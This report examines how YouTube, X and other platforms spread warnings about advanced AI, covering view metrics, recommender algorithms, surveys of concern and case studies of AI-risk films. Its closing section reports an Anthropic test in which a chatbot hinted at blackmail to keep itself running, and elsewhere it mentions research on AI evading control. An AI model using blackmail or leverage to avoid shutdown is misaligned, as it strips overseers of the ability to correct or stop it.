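# How social media and online video spread concern about advanced AI and affect its perceived urgency

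## What AI risk content is, and what reach, concern and urgency mean

AI risk content means videos, social media posts and podcasts mainly about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence, especially the loss of human control over it or human extinction. Researchers and campaigners had argued about these dangers for years in papers, specialist forums and long interviews. Since 2025 the same warnings have reached mass audiences on YouTube, TikTok and X. View counts measure part of that reach, but they don't show whether viewers believed the warnings or now want governments to deal with AI before other problems.

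AI risk content has no clear boundary. Some videos that AI safety groups pay for never mention extinction, and cover how fast the technology is improving or existing systems that behave in unexpected ways. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a YouTube channel on AI, felt after its first two films that it had been "circling around the central message", and made a third to go through a whole argument for worrying about loss of control. Any count of AI risk content depends on whether it includes videos that never mention extinction.

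### The claims and the dispute over them

The warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who issue them say that companies are racing to build it without knowing how to control it, and that this could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent. Some of them work at the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, the news site Common Dreams reported. Most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, though the article cites no survey. They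 think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. Another critic, Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the newspaper that money pouring into rival camps had polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights needed more scrutiny.

### How platforms count reach

On YouTube, a warning about AI usually reaches viewers through a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. An impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to a user, which YouTube counts when at least half of the thumbnail is visible for more than one second. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, it is between 2% and 10% for half of all channels and videos. Average view duration is how long a view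 lasts on average, in minutes or as a share of the video's length. Multiplying the average in minutes by the number of views gives watch time, the total time viewers spend on the video.

If a 20-minute video about AI risk gets 1,000,000 impressions and has a click-through rate of 5%, it gets 50,000 clicks. If the average view lasts 8 minutes, or 40% of the video, total watch time is 50,000 × 8 = 400,000 viewer-minutes, or about 6,700 hours. A more lurid title might raise the click-through rate to 8% but disappoint viewers, who then leave after 3 minutes on average. Clicks would rise 60% to 80,000 but watch time would fall 40% to 240,000 viewer-minutes, so which title did better depends on the measure used.

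On real accounts, unlike in the example, some views come from other websites, emails or the end screens of other videos, where YouTube does not count impressions. So dividing a video's total views by its impressions does not give its click-through rate.

Funders who want to compare videos have used the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. They multiply each viewer-minute by three weights, for the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with the funder's aims. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the 400,000 viewer-minutes above become 160,000 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. The weights are judgements, and a funder who set the audience weight at 2 instead of 1 would double the result.

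Since 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts playing by itself on the home page. The company now calls the older measure, which requires a click or a few seconds of watching, an "engaged view", and still uses it to calculate click-through rate and average view duration. YouTube had already dropped any minimum watch time for Shorts, its vertical clips of up to three minutes, on 31 March 2025. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) noted that the company had announced no restatement of older figures, so comparisons across the August date mix two kinds of count, and the data doesn't mark the change. A long video from 2025 and one from autumn 2026 with the same public view count probably did not have equal audiences.

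The number of views can differ from the number of people who saw a video or post. Three friends who watch a YouTube video together on one television produce a single view, in an example that PPC Land takes from YouTube's help pages. On X, view counts mostly overstate the number of people. X counts a view when a post is shown to a logged-in user, so a view there is closer to a YouTube impression than to a click. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who sees a post on the web and again on a phone adds two views, and users who look at their own posts also add to the total. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), confuses views with accounts. It reports that a resignation post by an Anthropic employee had passed 100 million views, then later describes "over 100 million accounts on X" as sending a message about public opinion. The number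 of separate users who saw the post must be smaller, and X does not publish it.

### Hearing of a risk, believing it, worrying and finding it urgent

Surveys can measure awareness, perceived likelihood, concern and perceived urgency, which view counts leave out, but reports on surveys often confuse them. Someone may have heard of the risk without thinking it likely. Concern is how worried people say they are, and it doesn't always match how likely they think the risk is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry about it more than someone who gives it 30% but thinks it is far off. Perceived urgency is the belief that AI risk is near and that society should deal with it before other matters. It has three parts, which need separate questions. The example wordings below are not taken from actual surveys.

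| What the question measures | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Before today, had you heard anyone warn that AI could cause human extinction? |
| Perceived likelihood | What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction this century? |
| Concern | How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction: not at all, a little, fairly or very? |
| Urgency: expected timing | If AI ever escapes human control, when do you expect that to happen? |
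| Urgency: salience | What are the most important problems facing the country today? |
| Urgency: willingness to act | Would you contact your elected representative about AI risk in the next month? |

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the issues a person cares about. The sample question doesn't mention AI, because naming it would put it in the respondent's mind. Salience can also be measured more narrowly, by ranking concerns about AI against one another. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. People can rank existential risk last and still worry about it a great deal.

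People can be well aware of the case for AI risk without believing it. Hank Green, a YouTube science presenter, has interviewed a co-author of a book predicting human extinction, and his channel SciShow ran a video sponsored by ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He has probably heard the case more fully than most people outside the field. Yet he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously.

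People can also believe in a risk without acting to reduce it. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first. Developers have incentives that ordinary viewers lack, so their behavior does not predict what an audience will do, but it shows that willingness to act cannot be inferred from a stated probability. Expected timing is also an unreliable guide, since a person who thinks catastrophe is both near and unstoppable has little reason to write to a senator.

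### From explanatory videos to mass reach

Robert Miles, a computer science graduate of the University of Nottingham, was making videos about AI safety well before chatbots were widely used. He began on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and later started a channel about AI safety, according to the notes to a podcast interview by Soroush Pour. The videos were explanations for people already curious about how AI systems work.

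The warnings became world news in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development. That May, a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how people then turned to AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though Lichtenberg likewise describes the extinction claim as circulating for years among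 researchers and on specialist forums, while politicians mostly could not safely raise it.

In 2025 advocates turned to bigger-budget films. After more than a decade of newsletters, articles and podcasts, 80,000 Hours launched the channel AI in Context, with companion accounts on Instagram and TikTok. Chana and Floyd, two members of the new video team, wrote that "today's world calls for video." They wanted to reach people who had lightly followed AI's progress and had not yet made up their minds. Their first long film, a dramatised account of the forecast *AI 2027*, has passed 10 million views. In autumn 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt to frontier AI development.

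AI risk content spread to politicians and cinemas in 2026. Early that year Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, released a video of researchers briefing him on superintelligence. They were Yudkowsky, Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems evade control. In March, MIRI (2026) told its supporters that a two-minute excerpt of the nine-minute video "went viral on Twitter". But yams, a user of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic, wrote in *yams's shortform* that the clip began at about 200,000 views an hour, then dropped off steeply and did not seem to have spread much beyond its usual circles. Both descriptions can be true, because "viral" may refer to the speed of the first hours. Because views fell so steeply, the early rate can't be used to estimate the total.

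Sanders then hosted a 75-minute livestreamed panel from the Capitol on 29 April with American, Canadian and Chinese researchers, which Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) called a rare cross-border discussion. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype, treated the panel as part of a "descent into doomerism". In September Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first such call by a prominent American politician according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That the viral clip came before the bill does not necessarily mean it caused it, since the researchers had briefed Sanders in person and their arguments could have had the same effect without being filmed.

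*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary, reached US cinemas in late March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks AI executives, worried researchers and sceptics what world his child will grow up in. By April its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube. According to the film's team, cited in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days and earned more in that time than an average documentary does in its whole run. MIRI still judged that it had not reached "a critical mass", and urged supporters to promote it once it was streaming on Peacock.

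The trailer had about 72 views for every ticket sold. The gap is much smaller in viewing time. If all 80,000 ticket holders watched the whole film, they would have spent 8.3 million minutes on it, compared with 11.6 million for the trailer at a generous two minutes per view. Neither number is a reliable measure of public interest. Before the release, MIRI had asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, bring groups and buy out whole cinemas, so some of the 80,000 tickets went to people who were already persuaded.

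### The steps between a showing and a decision

In a comment on an attempt to rank AI safety videos by cost, lucia, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that viewer-minutes measure consumption rather than change in the world, and proposed tracing the path from money and time, through finished videos and their reach, to reduced risk. For a warning about AI, that path starts with the recommender system, which selects who is shown the video. Those people then choose whether to click and how long to watch. Their choices matter to video makers and the organisations that pay them, since both want more of whatever held an audience. Some viewers share the warning, and a post can spread far beyond its author's followers. Exposure may then change what a viewer believes, which an experiment can test, and if enough viewers change their minds, national polls should eventually move. Even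 then, a worried public may consider AI less important than the cost of living and take no action on it.

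## How platforms decide who sees a warning about AI

Recommendations bring in more viewing on YouTube than subscriptions or searches do, according to a YouTube blog post. The audience for a warning about AI therefore depends heavily on software that the company describes only in part. X has published much of the code behind its feed. On both platforms, the software picks out a manageable set of candidate videos or posts, predicts how the user would respond to each, sorts them by a score, and learns from what the user then does.

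### From billions of videos to one screen

YouTube has billions of videos and a fraction of a second to fill a home page, so it can't score them all. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how Google's engineers dealt with this at the time. One neural network took a user's past watches and searches and picked a few hundred candidates out of millions of videos. It used collaborative filtering, which looks for videos watched by people with similar histories. A second network then scored those candidates using far more information about each video and user.

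Collaborative filtering can recommend a video without any information about its subject. If many people who watch physics explainers also watch a film about losing control of AI, the platform may recommend the film to other physics viewers, including some who have never searched for AI. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other tennis fans like jazz.

The newer method of picking candidates does use the videos' content. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemini language model for this job in *PLUM*, and YouTube now uses the result for both long videos and Shorts. They gave each video a short code derived from its content, so that videos with similar content, or that people often watch together, have similar codes. Then they trained the model further on watch histories and on videos' titles, descriptions and captions. Given a user's recent watches,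 the model generates the codes of videos they might click next, much as a chatbot generates the next word.

The new model spread its recommendations over many more videos. The number of different videos that made up 95% of its impressions was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. The long videos it recommended had a click-through rate 1.42 times as high, but the average view was 0.72 times as long, so each impression produced about the same watch time as before (1.42 × 0.72 ≈ 1.02). For a small channel with a film about AI, the wider spread probably matters most. A model trained on captions should be able to find likely viewers for a film before many people have watched it.

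Covington and colleagues found that the most useful information for scoring candidate videos was the user's past behavior toward similar ones, such as how many videos they had watched from the channel and when they had last watched something on the topic. If the user had recently seen a video's thumbnail and ignored it, the video's score fell the next time the page loaded. Someone who has watched three videos about AI risk is therefore more likely to be shown a fourth than someone who has watched none.

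YouTube has since tried to reduce the advantage that familiar videos have in its recommendations. Users rate familiar videos higher, so models trained on those ratings predict higher ratings for them, and recommendations become repetitive. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that YouTube has launched. It divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the user. Suppose the model predicts 4.5 for a new video from a channel that someone watches every week, and 4.0 for an AI film from a channel they have never seen. If the averages at those two levels of familiarity are 4.5 and 3.2, the corrected scores are 1.0 and 1.25. The AI film now scores higher, although the corrected rating is only one input to the final ranking. In live tests, the correction raised the share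 of watch time spent on unfamiliar content while overall watch time held steady.

The last step turns each user's response into training data. In the 2016 system, this included every watch on YouTube, even those in players embedded on other websites. The engineers did this partly so that when users found a video some other way, the recommender could quickly suggest it to others. A film about AI that got its first viewers from a newsletter could benefit from this. The engineers also used a fixed number of training examples per user, which stopped a small group of very active users from dominating the training. A few hundred fans who watched AI warnings all day would have had little more influence on the model than the same number of casual viewers.

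### The watch-time formula

Covington and colleagues ranked YouTube videos mainly by how long they expected a user to watch each time a video was shown. They didn't rank by the probability of a click because that often promotes deceptive videos that users don't finish. To predict watch time, they made a small change to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose a video has had N impressions, of which k led to a click, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, k / (N − k). The engineers instead weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. The top of the fraction then becomes total watch time:

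learned odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Average watch time per impression is the total watch time divided by N, the number of impressions. The learned odds equal this average divided by (1 − P), where P is the click-through rate, k / N. For small P, this is close to multiplying the average by (1 + P), so at a click-through rate of 5% the odds overestimate average watch time by about 5%. When the engineers weighted clicked and unclicked impressions equally instead, their measure of mispredicted watch time got 4.1% worse.

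Here is the calculation for two imaginary videos about AI risk, each with 1,000 impressions.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 80 |
| Average minutes per click | 10 | 8 |
| Total watch time, in minutes | 500 | 640 |
| Unclicked impressions | 950 | 920 |
| Learned odds | 0.526 | 0.696 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.500 | 0.640 |

Video B ranks higher, although its viewers leave two minutes sooner. With 80 clicks, it would produce more watch time than A if its average view lasted more than 6.25 minutes. The threshold is slightly lower under the learned odds, about 6.05 minutes, because dividing by unclicked impressions favors the video with more clicks. If B had a lurid title and its viewers left after 3 minutes, its odds would drop to 0.26 and it would rank far below A.

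The error grows as clicks become more common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, simulates users who click on half of all impressions. The learned odds were 12.6, double the actual average of 6.3, as the formula predicts for that click rate. The method is a poor fit for autoplay feeds, where nearly every impression produces some watch time. According to the post, engineers have adapted it for TikTok-like platforms by predicting something rarer, such as watch time above a threshold.

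### What YouTube says it optimises now

YouTube's stated goals for its recommendation system are now to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction, rather than to maximise expected watch time. The company relied on clicks until it noticed in 2011 that people often clicked on a video and didn't watch it. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later decided that not all watch time was equal, because people could stay up late watching videos and regret it.

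YouTube began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Most views don't come with a rating, so a model predicts what those viewers would have given, and YouTube tests the predictions against real ratings that it held back from training.

Surveys could reverse the order of the two videos in the table. If highly rated views made up 70% of A's watch time and half of B's, A would have 350 valued minutes and B 320. YouTube gives no formula for combining this measure with clicks, likes, shares and other signals, and says that the importance of each signal varies by user. It still tracks these signals separately. When He and colleagues tested their new candidates on long videos, views rose by 0.80% and satisfaction by 0.06%.

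A film about human extinction could do well or badly in such a survey. Two people who watched it to the end would have the same watch time, but one might give it two stars because it upset them and the other might give it five because it seemed important.

YouTube says that its home page relies mainly on a user's watch history, while the suggestions beside a video rely mainly on the video being watched. Someone who has watched technology channels for months could therefore find an AI warning on their home page. A person with no such history might see the same warning suggested beside an interview with Geoffrey Hinton after following a friend's link to it.

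YouTube can also overrule what viewers seem to want. For news and information, human evaluators judge how authoritative a video is, partly from the reputation of the speaker and the channel. YouTube promotes videos that score well and demotes "borderline" ones that nearly break its rules, such as those claiming that orange juice can cure cancer. Models trained on the evaluators' decisions apply the same standards across the site. The company's blog post does not mention AI, but a prediction that AI will cause human extinction would be hard to rate because experts disagree about it.

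### X's published formula

X started publishing code for a feed ranked by its Grok language model on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported. In its release of 15 May, X (2026) described how the For You feed draws on two pools of posts. One contains recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other contains posts from everyone else, which the software selects by comparing them with what the user has engaged with before. A model based on Grok then predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The score is a weighted sum:

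score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so a campaigner who posts ten warnings in a day can't expect all ten to rank equally well in a follower's feed.

X's list of predicted actions has a single entry for replies, and under that entry a reply thanking someone for a warning about AI counts the same as a reply calling it a scam. X's description leaves out the weights, so it is unclear how much either reply counts. The older code, which the company released in 2023 when it was still Twitter, gives some idea of the scale. According to the newsletter article *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, that code gave a report a weight of about −369 and a reply that the post's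 author engaged with a weight of +75. With those weights, a 1% chance of such a reply would add 0.75 to a post's score and a 0.2% chance of a report would subtract about 0.74, so the two would nearly cancel out. People who answered their critics could therefore raise a post's score considerably, as long as few people reported the post.

TikTok has described its feed only in general terms. In 2020 the company said it gives more weight to strong signs of interest, such as watching a longer video to the end, and that an account's follower count is not a direct factor. This would help a first video about AI from an unknown account, but the description is six years old and includes no formula.

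### What ranking by engagement promotes

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed for the same users, in a preregistered analysis. The ranked feed showed users more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. A post can therefore score well on predicted engagement without being something people want more of, which is the problem YouTube's surveys are meant to catch.

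In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how well the feed matches what users value. According to 404 Media's summary of the result, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's algorithm learns what users hate and gives them more of it, and fights in the replies drive engagement. Self-described Democrats got more ragebait, but the researchers could not determine why.

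Platforms may lose some engagement if they remove hostile posts. The Decoder described an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model identified political posts that, for example, supported violence or attacked opponents, and the extension showed one group fewer of these posts and another group more. The group that saw fewer spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, while greater exposure was associated with more anger and sadness. By contrast, YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style videos. The commercial reward for provocative content probably differs between platforms, so a campaigner can't assume that a style of warning that works on X will work on YouTube.

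A feed can also change which problems people consider important. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for several weeks, and surveyed them before and after. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification did not change.

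Switching the algorithm off had no matching effect. Gauthier and colleagues attributed this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. If AI risk content works similarly, the main effect of a recommended post may be to gain its author followers, who will then see later warnings under either feed.

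Changing YouTube's recommendations had much less effect on opinion. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they had built. They altered YouTube's real recommendations, over 125,000 in all or roughly 14 per person, to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. The altered recommendations substantially changed what they watched but had limited effects on their policy attitudes.

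The two sets of results are compatible, because Gauthier's users had weeks of exposure on their own accounts and could follow new people, whereas Liu's participants had one short session on an unfamiliar site. Liu's results give reason to doubt that a single evening of recommended videos changes many minds about a familiar political issue. They provide little evidence about the effects of months of exposure, or about subjects on which people have not yet formed an opinion.

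### Algorithm or audience

YouTube tells creators that "the algorithm follows the audience". Beaupré, who spoke for the company in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal, said the system pulls in videos for each viewer who opens the home page, more than it pushes videos out to people. On this account, AI warnings spread because people want to watch them. This explanation serves the company's interests by making viewers responsible for what they see, but it has some independent support.

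*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of users' choices from that of the recommender. The researchers programmed some bots to repeat the viewing of real users. Other bots stopped copying the user and picked videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups shows the effect of the user's own choices. Bots that relied only on the recommender watched less partisan content than bots that copied users, and the gap was widest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a partisan viewer switched to moderate content, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, while the home page changed more gradually. The researchers concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences,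 at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

But YouTube's 2019 changes are good evidence that algorithms matter. That year the company began to demote borderline videos, and in the US the watch time they got from recommendations to non-subscribers fell by 70%. There is no reason to think that demand for the videos collapsed at the same moment. Audience preferences can explain who watches what under a given set of rules, but the platform sets those rules and can cut a subject's reach even while viewers are still interested.

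A view count can't show how much of a video's audience came from viewer demand and how much from the recommender's choices, because viewers' clicks affect how often the recommender then shows the video. The *AI 2027* film's 10 million views on a new channel could reflect a large unmet demand for such films, or YouTube may have happened to show it early on to people who were likely to watch. YouTube says it judges each video by fresh data instead of the channel's past results, which would help a new channel in either case.

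None of these experiments measured AI risk content, so we can only infer from research on politics that platforms amplify it. The inference is strongest for the basic mechanics of ranking, because platforms score videos and posts partly on predicted clicks, watch time and replies, whatever the subject. A warning that holds people's attention should therefore get more impressions, unless the platform demotes it.

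Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking favored hostility toward political opponents. A post accusing AI executives of gambling with everyone's lives somewhat resembles that hostility, while a patient explanation of how researchers test AI models resembles it much less. The finding may not extend to frightening posts about AI, because fear of a danger that threatens everyone may not draw the same replies as anger at the other party.

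The bot results are also hard to apply to AI warnings. Heavy viewers of partisan videos already know what they like, but most people have probably never regularly watched videos about AI risk, so a recommendation may create their interest rather than follow it. On the other hand, if YouTube treats AI warnings as it treats partisan videos, someone who watches one and then goes back to cooking videos should soon stop seeing more warnings in the recommendations beside each video.

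The evidence from X may also be outdated. Milli's audit and Gauthier's experiment both predate the Grok-based code that X released in 2026, and the weights may have changed along with the model. To study AI risk content on X, researchers could collect the same users' feeds under both rankings and count the warnings about AI in each. On YouTube, they could have bots watch one film about extinction and record how many similar films the site recommends over the next 30 videos.

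## What makes people click on AI risk videos and keep watching

When 80,000 Hours released the first long film on its AI in Context channel in 2025, the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, had 8.9 million, 178 times the top of that range. The team's second film, which reached 2.7 million views, covers the episode that year in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Platforms show videos more often when people click on them and keep watching, but the team evidently could not predict that its own videos would get that response.

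### Two films on one channel

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), by a member of the channel's team, gives unusually full statistics for both films. The minutes per view in this table are the watch hours multiplied by 60 and divided by the views.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
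| Minutes per view | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Average view duration, as a share of length | 29% | 35% |
| Likes, as a share of views | 4% | 5.7% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

It is unclear whether the second film held people for more minutes per view than the first. Messinger's reported watch hours work out to about the same average for both films. Viewers watched a larger share of the second, which would fit that result if the second film were shorter. But Mihkel Viires, a reader of Messinger's post, put the average views at about 10 and 13.5 minutes, which implies that the second film was longer, at roughly 39 minutes to the first's 34. Rounding explains most of the gap between the two sources for the first film, since 1.45 million watch hours would give 9.8 minutes per view, but it can't explain the gap for the second. At 13.5 minutes each, 2.7 million views would add up to about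 608,000 watch hours, 45% more than Messinger reported. Perhaps the figures came from different days, or YouTube's average left out some very short views.

The *AI 2027* film had 3.3 times as many views and 3.3 times as much watch time as the other film. Average watch time per view was therefore about the same, so its lead came almost entirely from getting more people to start watching.

Whether 29% is good depends on the comparison. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, told Messinger that 40% to 50% was solid for long videos, but Messinger thought that benchmark was much too high. Two other 80,000 Hours videos, one on the risks from AI and one on the risks from engineered diseases, averaged 23.3% and 34.8% respectively. The average also doesn't show when people leave. The film would get 29% if everyone stopped about ten minutes in, or if 29% of viewers finished it and the rest left immediately.

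### What the makers credit

Messinger offered more than a dozen reasons for the first film's success, and the choice of topic has the best outside support. A BBC World Service video about the *AI 2027* forecast was also an outlier for its channel, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average, though both had different presenters and production teams from the film. But videos about AI risk don't always find an audience. ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The *AI 2027* forecast itself may have drawn people, perhaps because it is a story with dates.

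Messinger thought the story kept people watching, and that the MechaHitler film did less well partly because its second half "trails off". The retention figures don't fully support this, since viewers watched a larger share of the MechaHitler film. An emotional ending might still lead more viewers to send a film to friends. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, has also turned from industry news to narrative videos about how superhuman AI might take over. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

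Both films had similar production and the same host, Aric Floyd, who used to act. Phoebe Brooks, the producer and editor, came from the film world. The team had planned something closer to an explainer by the news site Vox and arrived at the cinematic look partly by accident. Viewers praised the lighting, and some guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. These qualities may explain why both films beat expectations, but they can't easily explain why one had three times the audience of the other.

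Messinger also said that 80,000 Hours sent the first film to the 500,000 people on its newsletter list, and that the click-through rate then rose over time. He took this as a sign that the people YouTube showed the film to liked it even more than the early viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. However, the team was switching to better thumbnails and titles during the same period, which should raise the click-through rate even if the audience stays the same. YouTube also doesn't count impressions in emails, so the rate would not have included clicks from the newsletter.

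People shared the first film more in group chats and on social media, but this directly explains little of its lead in views. If traffic shares apply to views, outside traffic brought about 356,000 of the first film's 8.9 million views (4%) and about 30,000 of the other film's 2.7 million (1.1%). That difference is roughly 5% of the 6.2 million gap between the films. Sharing could have had a larger indirect effect by giving YouTube early evidence of who would watch. Surprisingly, Messinger could see no clear bump in views after Hank Green, the science presenter, urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice so that YouTube would promote it, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

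### Why hits can't separate the causes

Many explanations fit the numbers equally well because there are only two films to compare and a dozen possible causes. The *AI 2027* film was the channel's debut, had the more popular topic and the stronger ending, and came out three months earlier. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain its lead.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, describe the same problem for online writing in general. Some topics attract more readers than others, and well-known authors can have audiences many times larger than unknown ones. A news event can create demand for a story that would have attracted nobody a month earlier. People also respond to an item's existing popularity, so small early differences caused by chance can grow large. A researcher who compares popular items with unpopular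 ones has to rule out these other causes before crediting the writing.

Studying only popular videos makes it harder to tell why they succeed, because unsuccessful videos may share the features that people credit for success. Most videos about AI have small audiences. *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, a study of Spanish-language videos, collected 514 that address the question "What is Artificial Intelligence?" and found that only 31 (6%) had more than 10,000 views. Some of the other 483 probably had a charming presenter or a strong opening too. To learn whether charm helps, one would need to know how common it is among these less-viewed videos.

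A better method is to change one thing and keep everything else the same. A film-maker can do this with thumbnails by showing the same film under four different ones, but reshooting a film with four different presenters is rarely practical.

### How the makers test thumbnails

AI in Context makes dozens of thumbnails for each film, most of them after launch. It starts with a few that the team likes and uses YouTube's testing tool to show different ones to different viewers. If one does well, the team makes more like it. If views are low or no version stands out, the team tries more varied thumbnails. It usually changes titles at a different time so it can tell their effects apart. Someone watches the results almost continuously for the first few days.

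At least two of the winning thumbnails for the first three films were made after launch, and Messinger called the continued testing "crucial." The team once tested thumbnails before launch with paid advertisements, but the results matched the later ones poorly. Large text has worked well and graphs surprisingly well, while the host's face has helped only sometimes. Messinger doubted that a title needs to withhold something to arouse curiosity, or that "grabby" phrases such as "dark reign" reliably help.

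When a creator tests several thumbnails for a video, YouTube picks the winner by share of watch time, so a thumbnail can lose even if it gets many clicks, because the people who click may leave right away. YouTube's *Test & compare thumbnails* explains that a thumbnail should also help viewers understand what a video is about, so they don't waste time on the wrong video.

The channel usually runs a test for about six hours, because it has found that the numbers often shift between the third hour and the sixth and then settle. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a test can take from a few days to two weeks. The difference is mostly a matter of audience size. For a test judged on clicks, a common approximation for the number of impressions that each version needs is:

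n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual click-through rate and d is the difference the test should detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a 5% rate from a 5.5% rate takes about 30,000 impressions per thumbnail. A film heading for millions of views can get that many in an afternoon, but a channel with 2,000 impressions a day would need about six and a half weeks to compare three thumbnails. A test judged by watch time would probably take longer, because watch time varies more than clicks do. YouTube warns small channels that some tests never reach statistical significance.

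Even on a large channel, the winning thumbnail's margin is probably inflated. The team sometimes drops a weak thumbnail before the result is significant, and the best of several dozen versions usually wins partly by chance. A six-hour test also samples only people who are awake during those hours. The method is good for finding a thumbnail that works well enough for one film, but less good for learning rules that apply to other films.

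### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Spartz told an audience of video creators in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The video covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail as a way to keep itself running. Spartz based the new word on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper. By his account, the video went on to get 10 million views. His channel has a little over 300,000 subscribers.

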